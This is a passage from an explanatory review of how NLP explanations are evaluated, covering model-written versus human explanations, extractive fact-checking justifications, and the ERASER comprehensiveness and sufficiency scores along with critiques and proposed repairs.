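| CoS-E | 20.3 / 44.8 | 7.2 / 78.9 | 2.9 / 93.5 |
| ECQA | 52.7 / 34.4 | 44.5 / 45.7 | 19.9 / 70.1 |
| e-SNLI | 63.6 / 24.8 | 49.6 / 40.7 | 49.9 / 43.2 |

GPT-3's explanations easily beat those in CoS-E, which are weak. With good examples, GPT-3 matched ECQA, and adding the filter put it well ahead. The human-written explanations in e-SNLI beat GPT-3's throughout, but good examples cut their lead from 39 percentage points to 9. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so these figures understate what current models can write.

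The preferences are less reliable than they look from the percentages alone. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.05 for the comparison of ECQA with filtered explanations, so the raters behind the 70% preference for GPT-3 hardly agreed on which items it had explained better.

It is also unclear what the raters rewarded. Their judgments of whether an explanation was acceptable had a correlation of 0.31 with its grammar but only 0.05 with whether it contained new information. Before filtering, GPT-3's explanations were more grammatical than the human ones but contained less new information than those in ECQA and e-SNLI. A version of the filter given only the explanation was around ten percentage points less accurate than the full filter at choosing acceptable explanations of commonsense answers. Much of what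 makes an explanation acceptable to raters therefore seems to be recognisable from its text alone.

Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that people should judge explanations instead of writing them, because judging is quicker and cheaper and several people can check each item. This is plausible, but the $15 an hour they paid raters can't establish the saving without the time each task takes. Having several explanations to choose from also helped. All three raters accepted GPT-3's single most likely explanation for 31.5% of sentence pairs, and at least one of its five explanations for 51.2%, so for nearly half of the pairs, filtering could not find one that all three accepted.

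### Do model-written explanations help classifiers as much?

In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025), Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues tested whether human-written and model-written explanations are equally useful as input. They used 840 sentence pairs from e-SNLI and all 750 health claims from HealthFC, which medical experts had labelled and explained. Four language models from 2024, including GPT-4o mini and Llama3-70B, wrote new explanations for both datasets.

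The researchers then added either human-written or model-written explanations to the input of two groups of classifiers. They fine-tuned four small models, such as BERT, with the explanations, and only prompted three larger language models. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no explanation. The ranges cover the four explanation writers, each with and without examples.

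| Classifiers | Dataset | Human explanations | Model-written explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | e-SNLI | +29.0 | +8.3 to +19.4 |
| Fine-tuned | HealthFC | +2.8 | +3.7 to +7.0 |
| Prompted | e-SNLI | +15.5 | −15.5 to −7.1 |
| Prompted | HealthFC | −9.0 | −7.6 to +5.2 |

Dhaini and colleagues describe the model-written explanations as highly competitive with human ones. The HealthFC results support this, although for the fine-tuned classifiers the advantage over human explanations was at most 4.2 points and mostly smaller than the variation between results. On e-SNLI, however, human explanations were far more useful, and the prompted classifiers did worse with model-written explanations than with none.

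They suggest that the difference comes from what the explanations contain. Those in HealthFC summarise medical evidence, which gives a classifier extra information, while those in e-SNLI spell out a logical step that may conflict with a large model's own reasoning. The claim about e-SNLI is hard to accept, because human explanations of the same logical kind raised the same models' accuracy by 15.5 points.

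A difference in the instructions may account for more of the gap. Dhaini and colleagues told the models not to reveal or hint at the label, but e-SNLI's crowdworkers had no such instruction. The classifiers also received explanations at test time, so any human explanation that revealed or hinted at the label would have raised accuracy without giving a better reason. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of better explanations, so its e-SNLI results are poor evidence that people explain better than models.

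### What a model-written reference loses

Replacing human-written reference explanations with model-written ones makes overlap scores a worse measure of plausibility. It doesn't make them a worse measure of faithfulness, because overlap with human references never measured that. A human reference is an example of what a person considers a good reason. If a model wrote the reference, a high overlap score shows only that two models produced similar text, which might be because they were trained on similar data or make the same mistake.

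Models can also copy errors from human-written explanations. When Wiegreffe and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with explanations from CoS-E, it reproduced the misspelled "rivers flow trough valleys", which could sometimes count as a perfect match when scored against CoS-E. A model that writes a whole dataset is also like a single annotator who writes tens of thousands of explanations, so the habits that Wiegreffe and Marasović worry about in prolific crowdworkers would appear in every explanation.

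A human-written explanation is also some evidence that its author found the label reasonable, especially when the author chose the label, as in *EX-FEVER*. A model's explanation is little evidence of this. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that GPT-3 could explain answers it had not predicted just as well as those it had, so they advised against using its explanations in real applications. If a dataset contains a wrong label, such a model will probably justify it fluently. People do this too, as Tan observes, but researchers can ask them to flag labels that look wrong, and they are somewhat independent of the models under test.

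Wiegreffe and Marasović favour a compromise in which people edit draft explanations instead of only accepting or rejecting them. In one study they cite, annotators who edited sentences for a natural language inference dataset introduced fewer telltale patterns than those who wrote from scratch. Editors would catch false statements and nonsense, but they would be less likely to catch a true but secondary reason, because when a draft is fluent they have little cause to look for a different one.

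## Do extracted sentences contain enough to reach the verdict?

An explanation copied from a journalist's report contains no invented facts, but it may leave out something the reader needs. Atanasova and colleagues' system for political claims explains a verdict by picking four sentences from the report. In 2020, they tested how well classifiers and people could reach the verdict from such extracts.

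### Picking four sentences

The claims came from LIAR-PLUS. PolitiFact's reports on them average 39 sentences and 904 words, excluding the closing summary. The summary, which serves as the human justification, averages four sentences and 89 words.

For each training claim, a program found the four sentences in the report that best matched the justification on ROUGE-2, the count of shared word pairs. Atanasova and colleagues then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict which sentences the program had chosen. For a new claim, the model scores every sentence in the report, and the four highest-scoring sentences become the explanation. A second, joint model also learned to predict PolitiFact's rating.

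Even the sentences that best matched the human justifications scored only 43.6 on ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 100. This limited how well a model imitating those sentences could score. The first model's extracts scored 35.7 and the joint model's scored 35.1. The best-matching sentences contained 49% of the words in the justifications, while the full reports contained over 70%, though a text of 904 words will match many common words by chance.

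### What classifiers could learn from the extracts

Atanasova and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the rating from different texts. The table gives their macro F1 (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the six ratings) on the test claims.

| Text given with the claim | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Four best-matching sentences | 0.300 |
| Full report | 0.313 |
| Full report, with joint training | 0.323 |
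| Human justification | 0.443 |

Because each classifier was trained on its own kind of text, the scores indicate how much usable information that text contains. They don't show whether a model that had read the full report would reach the same verdict from the extract alone.

Cutting the report to four sentences lowered the score by only 0.013. Most of the gap between the extract and the justification also exists between the full report and the justification, so poor selection can't be the main cause. The selection also had an advantage, because the program used the justification to find the four sentences, and a new claim has no justification. Even so, they were not necessarily the best choice, because the sentences closest in wording to the justification may not be the most informative.

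Oddly, an 89-word summary is more useful than the report it summarises. Length may partly explain this, because the classifier read at most 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and may have missed the end of longer reports. But the four extracted sentences are also short, and they scored lowest.

A better explanation is that the justification contains the journalist's reasoning. One claim, for example, is that America's last major oil spill from a drilling accident happened in 1969. According to the report, two American spills in 1970 rank eighth and tenth among the world's largest from marine well blowouts. The justification adds the conclusion that the 1969 spill was not the last major one.

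The justifications may also give away the rating. LIAR-PLUS leaves out sentences containing the rating or similar words, but other clues remain. In one justification, the journalist wrote of a politician's claim about unemployment, "Those are critical details Bramnick's statement ignores." The rating was "mostly false", which PolitiFact defines as containing some truth but ignoring "critical facts that would give a different impression". A classifier could learn to associate this phrasing with the rating without using any information about unemployment. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) reports the same problem in a different collection of 3,000 PolitiFact claims, where the evidence sometimes includes the definition of the rating, a direct hint or the rating itself.

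Atanasova and colleagues did not train a classifier on justifications without such phrases, so nobody knows how much of the gap those phrases explain. Removing them is also difficult. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to delete every sentence from fact-checking articles that stated or strongly implied the verdict. This filter would also delete good reasons. For example, one LIAR-PLUS claim is that Milwaukee County's bus fares are among the highest in the nation, and the justification concludes that they are about average for regular passengers. That sentence strongly implies "false" because it is the reason the claim is false.

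### What readers could learn from them

Atanasova and colleagues tested whether explanations gave readers enough information to reach a verdict. They asked annotators to read a single explanation and judge the claim true or false, or answer that the information was insufficient. Two annotators judged each explanation.

| Annotators' answers | Human justification | Extractive model | Joint model |
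|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 40.3% | 23.7% | 30.0% |
| Both "insufficient" | 6.5% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| Both wrong | 6.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Disagreed | 46.8% | 40.0% | 42.5% |

Both readers answered "insufficient" for a quarter of the extractive model's explanations. The share that at least one reader found insufficient could be much higher, because in some of the disagreements one reader may have given a verdict while the other answered "insufficient".

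The joint model did somewhat better, although its extracts overlapped slightly less with the justifications. However, the percentages seem to be based on 80 explanations per model, so the difference between 25.0% and 18.8% would be only five explanations. The human justifications had a larger advantage that is harder to attribute to chance, but phrases that reveal the rating would help human readers as well as classifiers.

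Agreement between annotators was low, ranging from 0.27 out of a possible 1 for the human justifications to 0.40 for the extractive model. Readers probably disagreed about the human justifications partly because PolitiFact rates many claims "half true", and even a reader who fully understands why has to choose between true and false. The higher agreement on the extracts is less encouraging than it looks, since readers often agreed that they couldn't tell whether the claim was true or false.

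### Why extracts repeat themselves and leave gaps

In a separate test, three annotators ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims from first to third, with ties allowed. For avoiding repeated or irrelevant material, the average rank was 1.48 for the human justifications, 1.75 for the extractive model and 1.79 for the joint model. For covering the important points, the human justifications again averaged 1.48, the extractive model 1.89 and the joint model 1.68.

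All three annotators ranked the human justifications as the least redundant on average, but one ranked them almost the same as the extractive model's (1.40 against 1.42). Agreement on individual rankings was 0.18 for redundancy and 0.26 for coverage, far below the 0.67 that researchers usually want on this scale. The difference of 0.04 between the models' redundancy ranks is therefore not meaningful. The joint model's better coverage is more credible, because each annotator separately put the three types of explanation in the same order.

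The method makes redundancy likely because the model scores each sentence separately and does not check whether the four it selects repeat one another. Reports and justifications often state the claim several times, so each restatement can score highly. For example, the politician Marco Rubio claimed that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. Two of the extractive model's four sentences repeat the claim, and a third is a fragment: "Rubio: 'The temporary modifications.'" The joint model also repeats the claim twice, but it adds that 699,924 trial modifications had been cancelled, which is slightly more than half. The human justification for this claim contains only an introduction and Rubio's words, with no reason for the verdict, so imitating it well would not have helped.

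Extracted sentences also lose the context that made them clear in the report. Another claim is that Congresswoman Gwen Moore was Wisconsin's most absent member of Congress and missed nearly 17% of House votes in one quarter of 2012. The extractive model's explanation quotes the claim and continues, "That, again, compares to the median of 2.5 percent", but omits the sentence that "that" refers to. It ends with the question of whether Moore really was the most absent member and omits the answer.

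The joint model's extract does answer the question. It places Moore at the top of the state's eight-member House delegation for that quarter and adds that she missed 6.98% of votes over the full session. But it doesn't explain why the rating was "mostly true" instead of "true". The journalist's reason was that Moore's opponent had cherry-picked her worst quarter. A reader might infer this from the numbers, but an extractive system, unlike one that writes new text, can state it only if a sentence in the report does.

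### Removing part of the evidence

Readers may guess a verdict or miss evidence for it, so their success or failure in reaching it doesn't show whether the text warrants it. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether classifiers detect when a text no longer warrants the verdict.

The researchers started with claims and complete evidence from three Wikipedia datasets: FEVER, HoVer (whose claims need sentences from several articles) and VitaminC (built from edits that changed a fact). They trained three classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and kept only the test claims that all three classified correctly. A program then removed either a whole sentence of evidence or an optional part of one, such as a date, a number, an adverb or a subordinate clause. The remaining text was still grammatical, so the classifiers couldn't use broken sentences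 to detect that something was missing.

The researchers selected 1,000 cases in which all three classifiers treated the remaining evidence as sufficient, 1,000 in which all three treated it as insufficient, and 1,000 in which they disagreed. Three crowdworkers judged each case without using their own knowledge. Their agreement was 0.81, much higher than in the 2020 study, probably because the question was narrower.

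When all three classifiers found the evidence insufficient, people agreed in 972 of 1,000 cases. When all three found it sufficient, people judged that something necessary was missing in 430 of 1,000 cases. These errors were more common when a whole sentence was removed (275 of 400 cases) than when only part of one was (155 of 600). This is not the classifiers' overall error rate, because it covers only cases where all three found the evidence sufficient.

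When the evidence was missing a necessary date, the classifiers detected the omission 63% of the time, compared with only 21% for a necessary adverb. One FEVER claim was that Atlantic Records originally released Celine Dion's album *Unison*. The remaining evidence gave only the release date, but BERT still returned "supported", perhaps because so many words in the evidence matched the claim.

The crowdworkers also recorded why the evidence was still sufficient. In 692 of those 775 cases the missing part was irrelevant, and in 83 the remaining text repeated it. Redundancy can be useful because a verdict based on two independent statements still has support if one is missing. The repetition in the PolitiFact extracts rarely helps in this way, since it mostly repeats the claim.

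Atanasova and colleagues reduced the problem by training on altered examples. They removed parts of the training evidence and labelled what remained insufficient if two other classifiers also classified it that way. They also added irrelevant sentences to complete evidence and kept the original label. BERT's score for judging sufficiency on HoVer rose from 58 to 75 out of 100, and its ordinary verdicts became slightly more accurate. The models tested were small and dated from before 2020, but Deng and colleagues found in 2026 that language models also keep many of their verdicts after the evidence they cited is removed.

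### What models learn from "not enough information"

Training on insufficient evidence helps only if the examples are realistic. FEVER's "not enough information" claims have no evidence sentences, so anyone training a classifier on them has to supply some text or leave the evidence field empty. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) showed how much this choice matters, mainly using SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and research abstracts.

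Three small classifiers were trained on examples in which a fixed placeholder replaced the missing evidence. All three detected insufficient evidence perfectly when the test used the same placeholder. When the test used text that was related to the claim but didn't settle it, they never answered "not enough information", because they had learned to recognise the placeholder.

Fine-tuning on placeholders also damaged Qwen2.5-7B, a larger open language model from 2024. Before any fine-tuning, it recognised 96% of 54 human-checked texts that were related but insufficient, partly because it answered "insufficient" too often. Afterwards, it recognised about 1%. Fine-tuning on a mixture of five kinds of insufficient evidence gave 86%, along with better accuracy on refuted claims. The test set is small, but the drop to 1% is too large to be explained by that.

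Extracts are almost always on topic, so one that leaves out a necessary fact resembles the related texts much more than the placeholder. A classifier's high score on "not enough information" therefore may not show that it would notice the missing fact.

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) found errors in both directions with Qwen 3.5, a newer model with 9 billion parameters. The study used 293 claims from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims. The system first searched only small collections of annotated evidence, so it was almost certain to find the right passages. It still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and in 33 of these cases the model had the complete annotated evidence. The model declined to give a verdict in 15 of the 33.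 In the other 18, the system's automatic checks overrode the model's verdict, for example because the model had not marked any single passage as supporting it.

The system then searched all of Wikipedia. It was right on only 14 of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", down from 49 with the small collections. It gave a definite verdict in 48 of the 51 errors. Most of its earlier success had been easy, because the small collections contained nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims. Some of the new verdicts counted as errors may be correct, since Wikipedia could contain evidence that the annotators never found.

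The 15 cases in which the model declined are harder to classify as mistakes. Given a description of a film as science fiction, it declined to refute the claim that the film is a horror film. The annotators considered the claim refuted, but a film can be both, and FEVER's own guidelines reject the similar inference that a Colombian singer can't be Canadian. Whether evidence is sufficient depends partly on how strict the standard of proof is. Pavlíček and colleagues also gave identical passages to ten models. Depending on the model, between 17 and 82 of 215 supported or refuted claims ended as "not enough information". Of the 476 such cases across all ten models, the model itself had declined to give a verdict in 391, and automatic checks had overridden its verdict in the other 85. The larger models did not decline less often, though the researchers had not checked that these passages contained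 the complete evidence.

In four of the 15 cases, the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators considered the claim refuted, but the model's objection was that the passages contained no information about the event itself. Professional fact-checkers often have to argue from a claim's origin. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) gives the example of the claim that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks. No document is likely to prove that producing the vaccines will never kill a shark, so fact-checkers rebutted the assumptions behind the claim. An extract can be sufficient for such a verdict only if it includes the claim's source or reasoning and shows what is wrong with it.

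## Does the model reach the same verdict from the extract alone?

An extract that leaves a careful reader undecided may still be enough for a classifier to reach its original verdict. To test this, researchers rerun the classifier on part of its input and see how its confidence changes. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores that measure this change in the ERASER benchmark, and both have become standard.

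### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A classifier's confidence in a verdict is the probability it assigns to that label. Let *x* be the full input, *e* the extract, and *m* the classifier's confidence in its original verdict. The scores are:

**Comprehensiveness:** *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *e*)

**Sufficiency:** *m*(*x*) − *m*(*e*)

Suppose a classifier refutes the Queen claim with a confidence of 0.90. Its confidence in "refuted" is 0.84 when it receives only the extract, and 0.35 when it receives everything except the extract. Sufficiency is then 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. This extract does well on both measures, because the classifier loses little confidence with only the extract and a lot without it. A lower sufficiency score is therefore better, despite the name, while a higher comprehensiveness score is better.

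The scores measure changes in confidence, so they don't directly show whether the verdict stays the same. With two possible labels, the model's confidence in its original verdict can fall from 0.95 to 0.65 without changing the verdict, yet this gives a poor sufficiency score of 0.30. If confidence falls from 0.52 to 0.46, the score is a good 0.06, but the verdict is reversed.

Neither score is much use without the other. If a classifier refutes the Queen claim because of the claim's wording, it will stay confident whatever evidence it receives, as long as the claim is still in its input. Any extract from the evidence, even an irrelevant one, will then score very well on sufficiency. Only a comprehensiveness score near zero would show that the extract made no difference.

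Comprehensiveness scores can mislead when an article contains redundant evidence. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, give the example of a FEVER claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence in the article says she married four times, and the next describes how the first three marriages and the last one ended. If a classifier relied on the first sentence, removing it might barely lower the classifier's confidence, because the second also supports the claim. The extract would then get a poor comprehensiveness score even though the classifier relied on it.

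### Averaging over extract lengths

Many explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of choosing an extract, so researchers must decide how many of the top-scoring words to use as the extract. DeYoung and colleagues suggest using the average length of the human highlights in each dataset. Alternatively, they take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, calculate the sufficiency score for each, and average the results. On FEVER, where documents average 327 tokens, these extracts range from about 3 to 160 tokens. On e-SNLI, the average input has 16 tokens, so the top 1% is less than one token.

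They tested three ways of ranking words. The first uses attention weights, which govern how much the network draws on each word as it combines them. The second uses gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to a word's internal representation would affect the output. The third, LIME, repeatedly deletes random words and fits a simple model to the effects. The table compares the three methods' average scores with those of a random ranking.

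| Ranking | FEVER, comprehensiveness | FEVER, sufficiency | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On FEVER, attention did no better than chance, and on e-SNLI its sufficiency was worse than chance. LIME was best throughout, but it had an advantage because it ranks words by the effect of deleting them, which is also what the scores measure. For this reason, some critics argue that the scores are themselves explanation methods, and that a good result may only mean that two methods are similar.

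A sufficiency score also means little unless it is compared with the score for random rankings on the same dataset. A score of 0.389 is better than chance on e-SNLI, while 0.122 is no better than chance on FEVER.

### Comparing scores between models

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) use two simple models in *Normalized AOPC* to show that the range of possible scores depends on the classifier as well as the dataset. Each model adds up the weights of four features, all present in the input, and outputs 1.0. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Since the models only add, the weights explain both perfectly.

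To measure comprehensiveness, Edin and colleagues remove the features one at a time, from most to least important, and average the drop from the original output over the steps. The first model's output has fallen by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, which averages 0.75. The second model's has fallen by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90. The second model scores better only because it relies on fewer features.

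Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the words could achieve for a given model and input, and rescale:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

A perfect ranking now gets 1 for comprehensiveness with either model. The correction can be large for real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

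Finding the limits exactly means trying every order of removal, and a 12-word text has 479 million orders. Edin and colleagues therefore use a search that extends only the most promising partial orders at each step. With BERT, this took about a minute for a 100-word text and ten minutes for a 512-token text. Keeping five partial orders was usually enough, but news articles required 1,000.

Normalisation often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations. It had much less effect on the ranking of explanation methods within one model, so the comparisons between methods in the table above probably still hold. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that had compared raw scores across models, and think those conclusions may need re-examining. However, the limits used to normalise scores also come from deleting words, so normalisation does not answer objections to deletion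 itself.

### Extracting first, then classifying

Another approach is to build a system whose classifier receives only the extract. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained an extractor and a classifier together, using the correct labels but no human highlights. Training minimised the classifier's error plus two penalties, one for each word selected and one for each switch between selected and unselected words. The second penalty favours phrases over scattered words. For a beer review that gave five stars for appearance, the extract was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

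Training the two parts together is difficult because a word is either selected or not, so the system can't learn by gradually adjusting the selection. It has to sample many extracts and learn from how well they work. Jain, Pinter and colleagues found in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) that the results varied greatly from run to run. On single sentences from film reviews, one version of the 2016 design scored from 0.47 to 0.84 depending on its random starting values.

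Jain and colleagues split the work into three steps:

1. They train a model on full texts and use it only to score the importance of each word.
2. They extract either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage.
3. They train a new classifier on the extracts alone.

The table gives the F1 scores of the best version of each design, all with BERT-based models. Jain and colleagues tried four versions of their own design and two of the older one, so comparing the best of each slightly favours theirs.

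| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Parts trained together | Parts trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topics of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

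These systems guarantee that the classifier used no words outside the extract. The classifier also trained on extracts, so they aren't an unfamiliar kind of input. But Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't explain why the extractor chose those words or how the classifier used them. The guarantee also covers only the new classifier, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know why an existing classifier refuted a claim.

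An extractor can also encode the verdict in its choice of words, as Jacovi and Goldberg showed with signals hidden in word positions. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, describe an extreme case where the extractor selects a full stop if the verdict is positive and a comma if it is negative. The classifier can then recover every verdict from one punctuation mark, so the extract is sufficient but contains no evidence. Penalizing long extracts doesn't prevent this, because a single punctuation mark is already the shortest possible extract.

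Joint training encourages such codes because it rewards the extractor for anything that helps the classifier. Jain and colleagues' extractor isn't rewarded this way, so training is unlikely to produce such a code. But the model that scores the words has processed the whole text and reached a verdict, so the words selected may still differ between verdicts in ways that the final classifier can learn.

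Glockner and colleagues used one network to choose the extract and reach the verdict. It read the claim with one sentence of the document at a time, and the sentence that produced the most confident verdict became the extract. On FEVER, the network was right 90.1% of the time, compared with 90.2% for a BERT classifier that read the whole document. The similar accuracy is unsurprising, because one sentence is enough for nearly all the claims in ERASER's version of FEVER.

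The questions in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, were designed to need several sentences, but the network classified 66.8% of the answers correctly from a single sentence. BERT classified 67.7% correctly from the full text, and always choosing the more common label would have scored 57.2%. Both classifiers were probably using shortcuts for many questions. For those questions, the extract was enough for the model to reach its verdict but was not adequate evidence that the verdict was right.

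The method failed on film reviews, where its accuracy averaged 61%, compared with 90% for BERT. Reviews often contain both praise and criticism, so the sentence with the most confident verdict may support the wrong one. Sentences outside the extract also affect the result, because the method compares their confidence with that of the chosen sentence.

### Why cut-up text is a problem

The main objection to the ERASER scores is that they depend on inputs unlike any in the classifier's training data. If the extract for the Queen claim is the November date, removing it leaves a sentence that ends "that album came out on". The classifier's confidence may fall because the evidence is gone or because the sentence is incomplete. The extract alone is just as unnatural, and a classifier can be very confident about a fragment for reasons unrelated to how it handles whole sentences.

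Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels the classifier's confidence on the full input. In the Queen example, 0.55 − 0.06 = 0.49, which is also the difference between its confidence on the extract alone (0.84) and on the text with the extract removed (0.35). An extract's combined score therefore depends entirely on the classifier's confidence on two pieces of cut-up text.

Hsia and colleagues exploited this to raise the scores without improving the explanations. They trained a second BERT classifier to recognise whether an input was a full text, an extract or a text with its extract removed, and which verdict the extract belonged to. They put this detector in front of the original classifier, which still handled full texts. The system reported a confidence of 1 in the corresponding verdict for an extract and 0 for a text with its extract removed.

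On film reviews, with the top 10% of words by attention as the extract, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The F1 score on ordinary reviews stayed at 92.4 out of 100, and the system generally gave the same verdicts and explanations as before. Comprehensiveness had a lot of room to rise because the original classifier's confidence still averaged 78% without the extract. Sufficiency had less room to improve and changed only from 0.11 to 0.09 (Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign, so that higher is better).

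With the detector, randomly chosen words scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness, while LIME, the best genuine method, scored only 0.38 without it. On FEVER, the detector raised LIME's score from 0.09 to 0.91, but the F1 score fell from 90.7 to 90.0, so the detector must have misclassified a few ordinary inputs as cut-up ones.

The scores correctly measure how such a system treats fragments, but people want to know how a classifier treats whole texts, and the detector leaves that almost unchanged. Even if nobody would build such a system except to cheat, ordinary classifiers could have a similar problem. Ordinary training places few constraints on how a classifier responds to fragments, so two classifiers could treat whole texts alike but get different scores for reasons unrelated to their explanations.

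### Proposed repairs

The most direct fix is to train the classifier on text with missing words. Hsia and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Hase and colleagues to add copies of each training example with random words masked. A drop in confidence is then less likely to be a reaction to the gaps. But this requires retraining, so it can't be used to test a classifier as it stands. In fact-checking, it may also teach the classifier to give verdicts without evidence, since a masked example could keep the label "refuted" after losing the date that refutes the claim.

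In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the most important words from both the training and test data, training a new model, and measuring how much accuracy it loses. Because the new model is trained on text with gaps, the gaps in the test data are not unusual inputs for it. However, Hsia and colleagues point out that it is a different model from the one being explained. It can also learn to use whatever evidence remains, such as the second sentence about Joan Crawford's marriages.

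Sun mentions a 2023 alternative that perturbs the internal representations of words instead of deleting the words. This makes the inputs less unnatural, but partly erased words still don't occur in ordinary text.

A fourth repair, EVAL-X, is meant to catch extractors that convey the verdict through an arbitrary code, such as selecting a comma for "negative". A separate evaluator, trained on randomly masked texts with their correct labels, predicts the label from the extract. Because the evaluator was trained separately from the extractor, it should not be able to decode the verdict, so a large gap between its accuracy and the original system's would reveal the code.

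Hsia and colleagues got around this check too. They took the classifier's verdict on a film review and selected the words in the review that were most typical of training reviews with that label, using no other information about the classifier. They counted the method as detected only if the evaluator's accuracy was more than 10% below the original classifier's 92.5%. The evaluator's accuracy was 62% with one word, low enough to be detected, but 84% with ten words and 92% with 100.

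The paper describes these extracts as encoding the verdict, but words typical of positive reviews are also evidence that a review is positive. The result is better described as showing that EVAL-X can detect whether an extract contains evidence for a label, but not whether the classifier used that evidence. It can therefore flag the comma, which contains no such evidence, but not a plausible explanation added after the verdict.

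Hsia and colleagues argue more broadly that these repairs deal with the unnatural inputs but give no positive reason to believe that the scores measure faithfulness. Researchers could get such a reason by checking the scores in cases where they know what the model relied on.

### Checking highlights against a known source

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, created cases of this kind from questions with short answers. They first asked a language model a question without any context, then asked it again with a passage that contradicted its answer. For example, if the model answered that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, they gave it a passage placing the club's headquarters in Ankara. Its second answer, "Ankara" or "Newport", showed whether it had used the passage or its memory,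 as in Abbas and colleagues' experiment with false dates. In other cases, they gave the model two passages with different false answers, so its answer showed which passage it had used.

The researchers tested five open models with up to 7 billion parameters and four ways of highlighting words. Three were standard: deleting each word in turn, integrated gradients, and attention weights. They devised the fourth, MechLight. It finds the attention head (one of the components that move information between words) that pushes the model most strongly towards its answer over the rival answer, and highlights the words that this head attends to. MechLight requires the rival answer, which is available in this experiment but often isn't in other settings.

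With one contradictory passage, deletion's importance scores for the top five words typically removed about 20% of an observer's uncertainty about whether the model had used the passage or its memory. MechLight's scores removed about 17%, and those from the other two methods about 9%. With two passages, MechLight's scores best showed which one the model had used, removing about 25% of the uncertainty.

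When the passages were long, every method was biased by their order. Deletion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later passage, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. The biases persisted when the researchers swapped the passages. The models may cause some of this bias, but opposite biases on the same models suggest that the highlighting methods contribute to it.

Sun and colleagues were surprised that integrated gradients and attention revealed so little, because both methods "score high on faithfulness evaluations". Their results only partly support that claim. They calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency for two of the five models on two of the four datasets. With a single passage, attention had the best comprehensiveness on Qwen2.5-7B but the worst on Pythia-6.9B. They included no random ranking for comparison, so "high" can only mean high relative to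 the other methods. They also suggest that faithfulness scores may be linked to usefulness, because deletion and MechLight did better at showing which passage a model had used.

With a single passage, integrated gradients had comprehensiveness within 4% of deletion's or better for both models and both datasets, but it was much worse than deletion at distinguishing answers drawn from the passage from those drawn from memory. MechLight, the best indicator overall, had lower comprehensiveness than integrated gradients in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. The sufficiency scores of all four methods were within 4% of one another in each combination, so they hardly separated good indicators from bad ones. The evidence covers few models, but it shows that a good ERASER score doesn't guarantee that highlights will reveal the source of an answer.

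The two tests may disagree because they measure different things. Deleting a word from the question can make any answer less likely, whether the model got it from the passage or from memory. A method that highlights such words can therefore get a good comprehensiveness score without showing where the answer came from. Sun and colleagues examined 50 cases per dataset in which a model had copied its answer from the passage but the answer was not among the top five highlighted words. On two of the four datasets, about half of these highlights concentrated on the question's wording.

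Integrated gradients was better at a narrower task. When a model had copied its answer from a single passage, the method often ranked the answer among the top few words, and it did nearly as well as MechLight. So if someone already knew that the model had used the passage, the method could help them find the answer in it.

The experiment works only when the passage and the model's memory disagree. In fact-checking they often agree, so the verdict could come from either. A verdict can also need both, as with the Rodney King claim when the passage doesn't mention population. Sun and colleagues note that no such known answers exist in either case, so nobody can yet check highlights this way.

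## Does newly written text serve better than extracted sentences?

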